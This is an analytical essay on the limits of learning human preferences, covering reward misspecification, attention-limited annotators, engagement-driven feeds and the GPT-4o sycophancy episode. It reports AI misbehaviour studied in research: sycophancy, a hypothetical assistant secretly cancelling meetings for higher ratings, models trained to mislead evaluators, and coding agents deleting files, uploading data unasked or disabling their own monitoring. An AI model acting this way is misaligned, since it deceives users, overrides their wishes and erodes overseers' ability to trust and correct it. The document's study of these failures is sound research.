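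A system can interpret a person's route literally, as an attempt to score points, or pedagogically, as a lesson. Suppose a person who is allowed to walk on the grass stays on the pavement. A system that interprets the route literally will treat it as only weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, since people who are allowed on both often choose the pavement anyway. A system that interprets it pedagogically will treat it as strong evidence, because a teacher would have stepped on the grass to show that it was allowed. If the person wasn't trying to teach, the second system will confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

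The literal reading worked better even for people who *were* trying to teach. This surprised Milli and Dragan because the pedagogic model was among the best in cognitive science, had been fitted to these same people, and predicted their behaviour fairly well. They found that a model can get better at predicting people's behaviour while getting worse at inferring what they want. Hong and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error can rise while the bound falls.

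### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which differences between a person and a standard model make the model give wrong answers. Their results are encouraging if we only need to know the best policy. A system that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational will find it as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. For two slots, this condition is again the assumption that β is positive. The person can be 60% reliable in one situation and 95% in another.

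Ranking all policies correctly is much harder than finding the best one. For ranking, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value for β, provided it is positive. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no mistakes, even if we only want the best policy.

None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor. In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure how far the inferred reward function can be from the true one, on a scale from 0 (the two rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). An error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, which is roughly the distance between unrelated reward functions.

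Because of potential shaping, even a small error in the assumed discount factor can lead to the wrong choice of route. Suppose the commuter's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer believes it is 0.91. The observer could infer a reward function that includes a bonus of 910 for reaching the coast and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 in advance, so the two cancel and the reward function still fits her driving. With her real discount factor, the penalty is worth only 900, so every visit to the coast appears to be worth an extra 10. If the real rewards on her commute are around 1, that extra 10 will decide the route. Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't help, because a bigger bonus and penalty would produce the same error.

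Errors about how the environment responds to actions can cause the same kind of failure. But these are worst-case results, in which one contrived reward function is enough to make a model fail. Skalse and Abate point out that ruling out such functions might prevent some models from failing. Neither result applies to a choice between two slots, because that choice has no next step. Skalse and Abate also allow that a model of behaviour with no misspecification might be possible in narrow domains.

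One of their theorems does apply to a single choice. If small changes in reward always produce small changes in behaviour, an arbitrarily small error about the behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. With rewards of 10.01 for 14:00 and 10 for 9:00, the user picks 14:00 in 50.25% of bookings. If we swap the rewards, she picks 14:00 in 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point about her habits would therefore be enough to make the assistant prefer the wrong slot.

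In this example the reversal is harmless, because the wrong slot is only 0.01 worse for her. Skalse and Abate's scale doesn't reflect this, because they rescale reward functions to the same size before comparing them. A nearly even split would never be much of a problem if it always meant that the two options were nearly equally good.

### Close or hidden

It doesn't always mean that. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people can also be evenly split because the difference between two options is large but hard to notice. Xing's model of a comparison is

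ln(P / (1 − P)) = η + β × Δ

where P is the probability that a person picks the first option. The left-hand side is the log-odds of that choice, which in the Bradley-Terry model is simply the difference in reward. Δ is the difference in reward that the person would recognise after considering everything relevant. β works like the rationality parameter, but it now measures attention and can vary from one comparison to the next. The number η is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first answer or the longer one. Xing bases the model on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people have limited attention and spend it where it is worth the effort.

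Suppose annotators compare two answers about a drug dose, the rewards of the answers differ by 0.1, and β is 1. The log-odds are 0.1, so about 52.5% of annotators pick the better answer. The rewards of another pair differ by 10 because one answer gives a dangerous dose, but checking it takes a calculation that hardly anyone does, so β is 0.01. The log-odds are again 0.1, so the split is the same and the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs a reward gap of 0.1.

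### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing never lets β be negative, so the model grants the assumption that was enough for the two slots. For more than two options, it may not be enough. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. B and C are the same answer except that C leaves out a warning, which anyone can see. A calculates the dose from body weight, so comparing it with either of the others takes work:

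| Comparison | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Share who pick the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 58.3% |

The majority is right every time. But developers who train a reward model need one score for each answer. When log-odds are this small, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is almost the same as looking for scores whose differences match the log-odds as closely as possible. If we set C's score to 0 and write A and B for the other two scores, we have to minimise

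(A − B − 0.1)² + (A − 0.1)² + (B − 0.5)²

At the minimum, 2A − B = 0.2 and 2B − A = 0.4. This gives A a score of 0.267 and B a score of 0.333, so the reward model ranks B first. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer the second-best answer.

The calculation uses the exact percentages that an unlimited number of votes would give, so sampling noise doesn't cause this effect. It also occurs when the votes aren't nearly tied. If we multiply all the log-odds by four, the majorities become 60%, 60% and 88%, and B still comes out ahead, by 1.11 to 0.98.

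B wins because its large lead over C raises its score above A's. If every comparison got equal attention, A's lead over B plus B's lead over C would equal A's lead over C, measured in log-odds. Here the first two leads add up to 0.6 and the third is 0.1, so no set of scores can match all three. Xing proves that matching scores exist only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A.

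The result also depends on how often the developers ask about each pair. If they compare A with B three times as often as the other pairs, the same calculation gives A a score of 0.314 and B a score of 0.286. This puts A back in first place, even though the annotators and their preferences are the same.

### Why more votes don't help

The votes don't contain enough information to determine the rewards, so a better fitting method wouldn't solve the problem. If there are no default tendencies, any rewards that put A above B and B above C fit the table, including 100, 1 and 0, as long as we choose β to match. If there may be default tendencies, the votes don't even determine the order. C could be the best answer and A the worst, with annotators leaning the other way out of habit. Xing proves in general that we can't separate reward, attention and habit using votes alone, however many there are.

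This is an impossibility result about single, immediate judgements. In one respect it is harder to dismiss than Theorem 1, whose proof relies on an unrealistic planner, because the ambiguity remains even though Xing's annotators are realistic. They respond to quality when they notice it and fall back on habit when they don't.

Votes can still be very expensive even when they are informative in principle. Suppose there are no default tendencies, the developers know β, and they only want to find out which of two answers is better. If the true gap is δ and they will accept a probability of error of at most α, the number of votes they need is at least

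4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, developers need at least 4 votes when β is 1, at least 324 when β is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when β is 0.01. If β is zero, no number of votes is enough. In the standard model, an evenly split pair is the most informative kind, so developers may ask about such pairs more often to use their budget well. But if inattention caused the split, these votes are the least informative ones they could collect.

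Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from pairs of language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. If each model had a single true score, the log-odds would sum to zero around every loop, apart from chance. Xing found that no set of scores could explain 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

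A single score per model describes these votes very closely but not fully. After a rough correction for chance, the scores lose only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. If ties count as half a win for each side, the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. Loops can also appear even when every voter pays attention, because the data combine different voters and prompts.

A good fit is only mildly reassuring, though. Suppose annotators pay full attention to all three answers, but out of habit they add 1.5 to B's score for its length. The fitted scores are then 2 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds cancel around the loop, so the scores fit perfectly, but B is wrongly ranked first.

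### Getting more out of each question

If votes can't separate reward from attention, developers need other evidence. Xing suggests response times, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time. Each choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but almost none about how much closer. The response time gave 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

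Developers could record this with little effort, but I doubt it would catch the worst cases. The bars were in plain view, but an annotator who never thinks to check the dose may respond exactly as if the two answers were equally good.

Another remedy is to direct people's attention. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. Someone may demonstrate carefully how to avoid a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. The paper's system detects which features the demonstrations neglected, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the user to choose between pairs of movements that differ in those features. It can also display a message about what to look at.

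In simulations, choosing questions this way improved results after five questions by an average of 13% over a standard method, and by up to 30.8% in one setting. In a study with 12 people, the choice of questions and the message each helped, and combining them helped more. But people who concentrate on one feature reveal little about how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of the message peaked after a few questions and then declined. The designers also have to list the features that might matter, so the method can't direct attention to one that nobody thought of.

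Assistants that make proposals face the same ambiguity. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who is less likely to accept a proposal if it is hard to check. In its example, a change of size 1 is worth 1 to the user, minus 0.5 for the effort of checking it, so she accepts it 62% of the time. A change of size 3 is worth 3, minus 4.5 for effort, so she accepts it only 18% of the time. If the calendar assistant offers to reorganise her whole week and she refuses, it may wrongly conclude that she likes her week as it is.

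Zhu and colleagues show that the best way to find out how burdensome checking is for her is to propose changes she will probably reject, which in this illustration are of about size 3. Their planner, which weighs the information a refusal would provide against the chance of acceptance, beat simpler methods in simulations when checking was the main obstacle. They haven't tested it on real users.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

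Attention can't help if the relevant facts aren't on the screen. Suppose the calendar user rates her assistant after reading its report on each booking. When the report is brief, she suspects a 20% chance that the assistant cancelled one of her other meetings without mentioning it, which would cost her 10. The assistant could behave in three ways:

| What the assistant does | True value | Her rating |
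|---|---|---|
| Books a good slot, cancels nothing, reports briefly | 10 | 8 |
| Books a slightly better slot by secretly cancelling another meeting, reports briefly | 1 | 9 |
| Books the good slot and sends a full account that takes time to read | 8.5 | 8.5 |

She takes off 2 points (20% of 10) for a brief report. Training on her ratings favours the secret cancellation. If the developers made that impossible, training would favour the long account over the brief report, although the brief report is better for her.

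*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that these are the only two ways to go wrong in this setting. A rating equals the true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. So if a policy is worse than the best policy but gets a higher rating, people must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy. The paper calls the harmful form of the first deceptive inflation, as in the secret cancellation, and the harmful form of the second overjustification, as in the long account.

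A possible remedy is to model what evaluators believe. If the developers have the full logs and know that the user suspects a cancellation after one brief report in five, they can work out from the 2 points she takes off that a cancellation does her 10 points of harm, and correct her ratings. This requires another assumption about her, and if they thought she was suspicious only one time in ten, they would put the harm at 20. But in this example even a bad estimate is good enough, because the harm comes out as at least 2 whatever level of suspicion they assume. The secret cancellation is therefore worth at most 9, and the honest brief report is still the best.

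### Small average errors and large losses

Even a reward model with a small average error can cause large losses once a system optimises for its scores. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers to a prompt, and the original language model gives each of them equally often. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 5. The last answer is worth −10, but the reward model scores it at 10. The average error is only 0.02, so testing typical answers would probably not reveal the problem. A system that always picks the highest-scoring answer will pick the bad one every time, with a regret of 15.

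The usual safeguard is the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Under the standard form of this penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where λ is the strength of the penalty. In this example, the strength makes an enormous difference:

| Strength of the penalty, λ | Chance of the bad answer | Regret |
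|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 14.3 |
| 1 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.2 |

A strong penalty protects against errors like this one, but it also holds the system back when the reward model is right. Choosing λ well requires some idea of how wrong the reward model could be on rare answers, which tests on typical answers don't provide. Hong and colleagues avoid a similar problem by studying errors in the inferred reward rather than the resulting losses, because a new environment can magnify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards.

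A small average error does guarantee a small loss if every option comes up often enough in testing. If the average error is ε, an option that makes up a share p of the test data can't have an error of more than ε/p. A system that picks the highest-scoring option loses at most twice the largest error compared with the best option, so its loss is at most 2ε/p, where p is the share of the rarest option. With two meeting slots that each come up half the time, an average error of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.08. With 1,000 equally common answers, the limit is 40, which is useless if the answers differ by at most 15 in value. A chatbot can give so many different answers that most will never appear in any test, so this argument guarantees nothing about its loss.

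## Have deployed systems misread immediate and stated preferences?

Social media feeds, chatbots and coding agents work from what people click on, rate or ask for in the moment. None of them is designed to learn what a person ultimately values, so their record is a good test of the practical claim that narrow learning needs only weak and defensible assumptions.

### Feeds that learn from clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform could make people worse off even if its only goal were their happiness. In the paper's example, a party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that someone will take it away. The paper models a person as two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" takes the next chip because it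 is there, and a forward-looking "system 2" knows how many chips it wants.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While system 2 is interested, an item is also worth v to her on average. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking system 1, and then she goes on to the next item whether or not system 2 wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of items in a session is

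1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the average net value of the session to system 2 is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when each item only takes up her time.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and the platform tries two ways of making sessions longer:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
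|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.933 | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.909 | 15 | 0 |

Both changes triple the length of a session, but one triples the session's value and the other reduces it to nothing. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between them. If the platform makes the content any more moreish, the user will suddenly stop visiting, because system 2 decides whether she opens the app.

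A user who watches one more video may have wanted it, or she may have watched it regardless of what she wanted, so planner-reward ambiguity arises even for a preference this immediate. The second explanation resembles the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which ignores its reward function, but here it is a realistic account of how people behave. Kleinberg and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with the normative assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, although they acknowledge that one could instead say she has two inconsistent sets of preferences.

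Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that a platform could learn more by surveying its users, or by counting how many people visit as well as how long they stay. It could also insert a break and see who leaves, since people who stay only because of system 1 should leave more often. But this last method depends on the designer's assumptions about how a break affects people, and they warn that such conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone".

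### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter. The platform ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they described its tone and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

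The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations (by a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one):

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
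| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users liked the tweets the algorithm chose very slightly more than the most recent tweets. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than the most recent ones, even though Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. If we take users' answers at face value, the assumption that people engage with what they want barely held for the feed as a whole and failed for political tweets.

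It isn't obvious that we should take stated preferences at face value. Someone who replies furiously to a tweet and then says she doesn't want to see more like it may be admitting that her reply was a lapse, or she may enjoy the fight and not want to say so. Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

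Milli and colleagues worry that ranking by stated preferences could reinforce people's bias towards their own group. But calling this a bias means judging that people would be better off hearing from their opponents, and neither their clicks nor their answers support that judgement. The study is also limited by its sample, which was younger and more often Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and by its re-ranking, which drew on only about twenty tweets per person.

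### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made a model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

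An invented example shows how giving a useful signal more weight can change which answer a system favors. Suppose a user says she is going to quit her job tonight. The main signal gives a cautious answer 6 points and an enthusiastic one 4, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the cautious answer scores higher, 5.6 to 5.0. If it has 40%, the enthusiastic answer scores higher, 6.0 to 5.2.

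OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday the company had concluded it had made a mistake, and on Monday it began to restore the old version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

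A thumbs-up can mean that an answer helped or that it felt good to read, so it is ambiguous in the same way as a click. The episode doesn't show how much of the harm the thumbs signal caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Do people want a sycophantic chatbot?

Later experiments isolated the effect of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one came away more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

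In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, and the sycophantic chatbot's users didn't spend less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Yet another group, asked what they wanted from a chatbot, cared much less about getting emotional support from it than from friends and family.

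A user's own ratings can also change within a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They had adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. Users rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Users of these versions also grew sadder about conversations ending, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. The first day's ratings overstated how highly the same people would think of the product four weeks later, and we can see this problem without a theory of their deepest values.

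The largest study of real conversations suggests that ratings reflect only the mistakes that users notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over value judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a thumbs-up more often than average.

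Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more than average, and most of these users showed no regret. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a different answer, but they suggest that a system trained on such ratings would learn to avoid writing messages that users regret sending and would not learn to avoid leaving users with false beliefs.

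A reward model can be less biased than raw ratings and still fail to correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On prompts that invited this kind of harm, the answer it rated best out of up to 32 was harmful about as often as one picked at random.

### Answers that convince people who can't check them

A chatbot can also gain approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the second, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one.

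For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two different reward models, one built for that task and one based on general human preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, as a stand-in for the quick checks that people make. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it had a large effect on the evaluators:

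| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

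The evaluators kept making an effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, as they had before the training, and spent slightly longer than before on the programs. The trained model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to write tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

These numbers probably exaggerate the risk from ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and had an incentive to sound correct instead. When they fixed these problems, switched to a newer model and let it reason step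 by step, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if similar flaws explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply there that such cuts are common in training software, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what can happen when the source of reward can't check the facts, as with the annotators who don't calculate the drug dose, but weak evidence about how often this happens in practice.

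### Agents that exceed their instructions

A person who types a request tells a system what she wants more directly than she would through clicks or ratings, but she rarely lists everything she doesn't want. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests AI agents on harmless requests that they could complete without doing anything the user hadn't authorised. In one case, a user asks for a tidy-up, and three of four agents destroy a file called .env.old, a kind of file that often holds old settings and passwords. The user could have made the same request whether she was happy to lose the file or was keeping it as a backup and hadn't thought to mention it.

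*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports results from 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Agents that could act freely overstepped much more often than one designed to ask before continuing.

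The survey suggests that Claude Code was reacting to the sentence about its limits rather than inferring them from the task. A simpler explanation is that the sentence gave the agent information it couldn't get any other way. Either way, one line about what the user would mind made a large difference. The researchers built these scenarios to test for overstepping, so 17.1% isn't an estimate of how often overstepping happens in everyday use.

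Agents can also go wrong by following one part of a request too literally. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an incident in which a user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names of lakes above a certain size. The model found the right answer by running code, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file it could cite to the internet without asking. OpenAI's disclosures of October 2026, covered in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), also include agents that took routine instructions as permission to do things nobody had asked for.

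An agent can overstep without misreading what the user wants. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gives agents 30 security-testing tasks in which the only way to reach the goal is to break a written limit. An agent that breaks the limit had the information about what the user wanted and didn't act on it, so a better method of inferring preferences wouldn't fix the problem.

### How did anyone know these were mistakes?

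Narrow systems have an advantage, because people found these errors and corrected some of them quickly. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, whereas a mistake about what people want for the next century might not show up until it was too late to fix.

But the GPT-4o error was unusually easy to notice because the chatbot's personality changed over a weekend. Gradual changes are harder to spot and to explain. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, and they couldn't determine why. We also know only about the errors that somebody noticed, and the Claude users who had come to believe something false mostly didn't complain.

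Researchers who identified errors always relied on evidence other than the signal the product had learned from. Wen and colleagues had an answer key and paid evaluators more for being right, so the evaluators almost certainly wanted correct answers. A written limit on what an agent may do is almost as good as evidence of what someone wants. Kirk and colleagues could compare a person's early ratings with later ones, which is persuasive if we assume that people judge a product better once they know it well. Milli and colleagues had survey answers that conflicted with clicks, and it is less clear which to believe.

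OpenAI had the least evidence to work from. The users in its trial had liked the update, and OpenAI reversed it because the model's behaviour didn't meet the company's own expectations, including those in a published document that discourages sycophancy. In its account of the episode, OpenAI says that it is ultimately responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Another company could have concluded from the same ratings that people enjoy encouragement, and for some users it would have been right. OpenAI pointed out in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

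OpenAI was probably right about most of its users, since few people would want a chatbot to urge them into impulsive decisions if they thought about it. That is a mild assumption, but the company couldn't have learned it from the thumbs-up data, which favoured the sycophantic answers.

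## Can a system learn what people want as a means without knowing the end?

The calendar user may like 14:00 only because it lets her catch a cheap train. Her reason makes no difference to a single booking. But when the train company changes its fares, an assistant that has learned only that she likes 14:00 will keep booking it, while one that has also learned about the train will look up the new fares.

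Narrow value learning, as Christiano defines it, deals with subgoals like this one and not with people's final goals. If a system has to know the final goals to handle the subgoals properly, it also needs normative assumptions about the final goals. The practical claim that narrow learning needs only weak and defensible assumptions would then be harder to sustain.

### The exchange between Dai and Shah

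The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's essay about ambitious and narrow value learning. He asked how a system that had learned to value dollars would know if they no longer bought anything. Shah replied that by default it wouldn't. Dai then asked who was responsible for noticing. If it was the user, she would have to foresee the devaluation and retrain the system before it sold everything else she owned for dollars. If the system was supposed to ask her, Dai wanted to know what it would do while she was asleep.

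Shah hoped the system could work out when to ask. He pictured priorities that shift slightly, so that no single night matters much but errors build up if nobody corrects them. In the meantime, the system would carry on as before and keep the user's options open where it was unsure.

Dai doubted that a narrow learner could learn an instrumental goal, such as keeping options open, without knowing the final goals it serves. Keeping options open looks simple to someone who knows the final goals and can see which options serve them, but a system that doesn't know them would have to learn a long list of unrelated facts. Dai compared this to learning a big multiplication table without the concept of multiplication, which leaves the learner with no way to extend the table.

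Shah replied that anyone trying to help a person without knowing what they want has a reason to keep that person's options open. He didn't mean that the system should learn options as another thing people value. But Dai pointed out that a narrow learner has no concept of helping, only an algorithm that infers subgoals. Shah granted that with a short enough horizon, it could be better to act on the most likely goal.

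A train ticket shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure which of two conferences the user wants to attend. The right ticket is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing, so a fixed ticket to the likelier conference is worth 6 on average. A flexible ticket costs 3 more but lets her choose the destination tomorrow, so it is worth 7. If the assistant's model only covers events up to tonight, it leaves out her choice tomorrow. It then values the flexible ticket at only 3, because it assumes the same 60% chance of the right destination at a higher price, and the assistant buys the fixed ticket.

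Dai also asked what a system would learn about resources. It could learn how much each one is worth to someone in circumstances it has already seen, which is fairly easy but won't extend to new ones. Or it could learn what a resource is in general, recognise new kinds, and work out how to trade them off as circumstances change. Shah had something closer to the second in mind, based on what people can do. Dai was sceptical that a system could judge the relative worth of resources in a new situation without a rough idea of what they were ultimately for. He argued that people can do this because they already have a fairly good idea of one another's final values and rely heavily on it when they infer subgoals.

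Shah largely agreed. He expected the system to have learned that people don't want to die, that they probably want conscious life to continue, and that they probably prefer happiness to suffering. The system would use this knowledge to interpret narrower wants but couldn't turn it into a function to maximise. Dai suggested comparing it to a human assistant, who knows roughly what the boss wants from life but doesn't try to maximise it. Shah accepted that he was mostly hoping to use narrow learning to build a corrigible system, meaning one that lets people correct it.

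By the end, neither of them was defending a system that knows only subgoals. They left open how much a system has to know about ends, and whether that knowledge is as hard to justify as the full set of values an ambitious learner needs.

### How rough can the idea be?

A system can predict that people avoid death without making a normative assumption. To treat that avoidance as evidence of what people want, it has to assume that people tend to pursue what they want, as it does for the two meeting slots. That assumption is about as safe for death and suffering as it is for the meeting slots.

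A rough idea of a user's ends requires far fewer assumptions than a full reward function, but it can't settle close trade-offs. Suppose the user's past choices between taxis and buses suggest that an hour of her time is worth somewhere between £10 and £50 to her. If a taxi would save her an hour for £5, the assistant should book it, because even the lowest estimate is higher than the fare. If the taxi costs £30, it should ask, because the fare falls within the range. Now suppose her father falls ill and she has to get to the hospital. An hour may suddenly be worth hundreds of pounds to her. An assistant that knows people want to be with a sick parent can tell that its old range no longer applies, even though it can't work out the new figure.

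Shah's other condition, that the system doesn't maximise its idea of people's final values, also limits the damage from mistakes. If the assistant believes the user cares twice as much about saving money as she does, it may ask her an unnecessary question about a taxi, whereas an assistant that maximised those mistaken values might cancel her holiday. But a narrow learner still has to maximise something, and it will maximise the subgoals.

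### When a system scores a means as an end

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains why terminal values can be added up, but adding up instrumental values may count the same good twice. An event has its terminal value whatever happens later, while its instrumental value depends on what is expected to follow. If a journey is worth £30 to someone, the ticket is also worth £30, but having both isn't worth £60, and a second ticket for the same seat is worth nothing.

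*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, AAAI, 2026) shows how much damage this kind of double counting can do. In its opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and be thinking of her health. Suppose she gets 1 from the taste of vegetables and 3 from ice cream, but expects the vegetables to do her 4 points of good later. She picks them by 5 to 3. She would make the same choice if health meant nothing to her and she got 5 from the taste. If we assume that people tend to pick what is better for them, we can infer that vegetables have the higher total, but not how much of it comes from taste and how much from health. An ice cream as healthy as vegetables would be worth 7 to Alice in the first case and 3 in the second.

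Marklund and colleagues write r for the reward of being in a state and V for its value, which is how much reward a person can expect from that state onwards, compared with the long-run average, if everything goes as well as possible. A learned reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its units and zero point,

r̂ = (1 − κ) × r + κ × V

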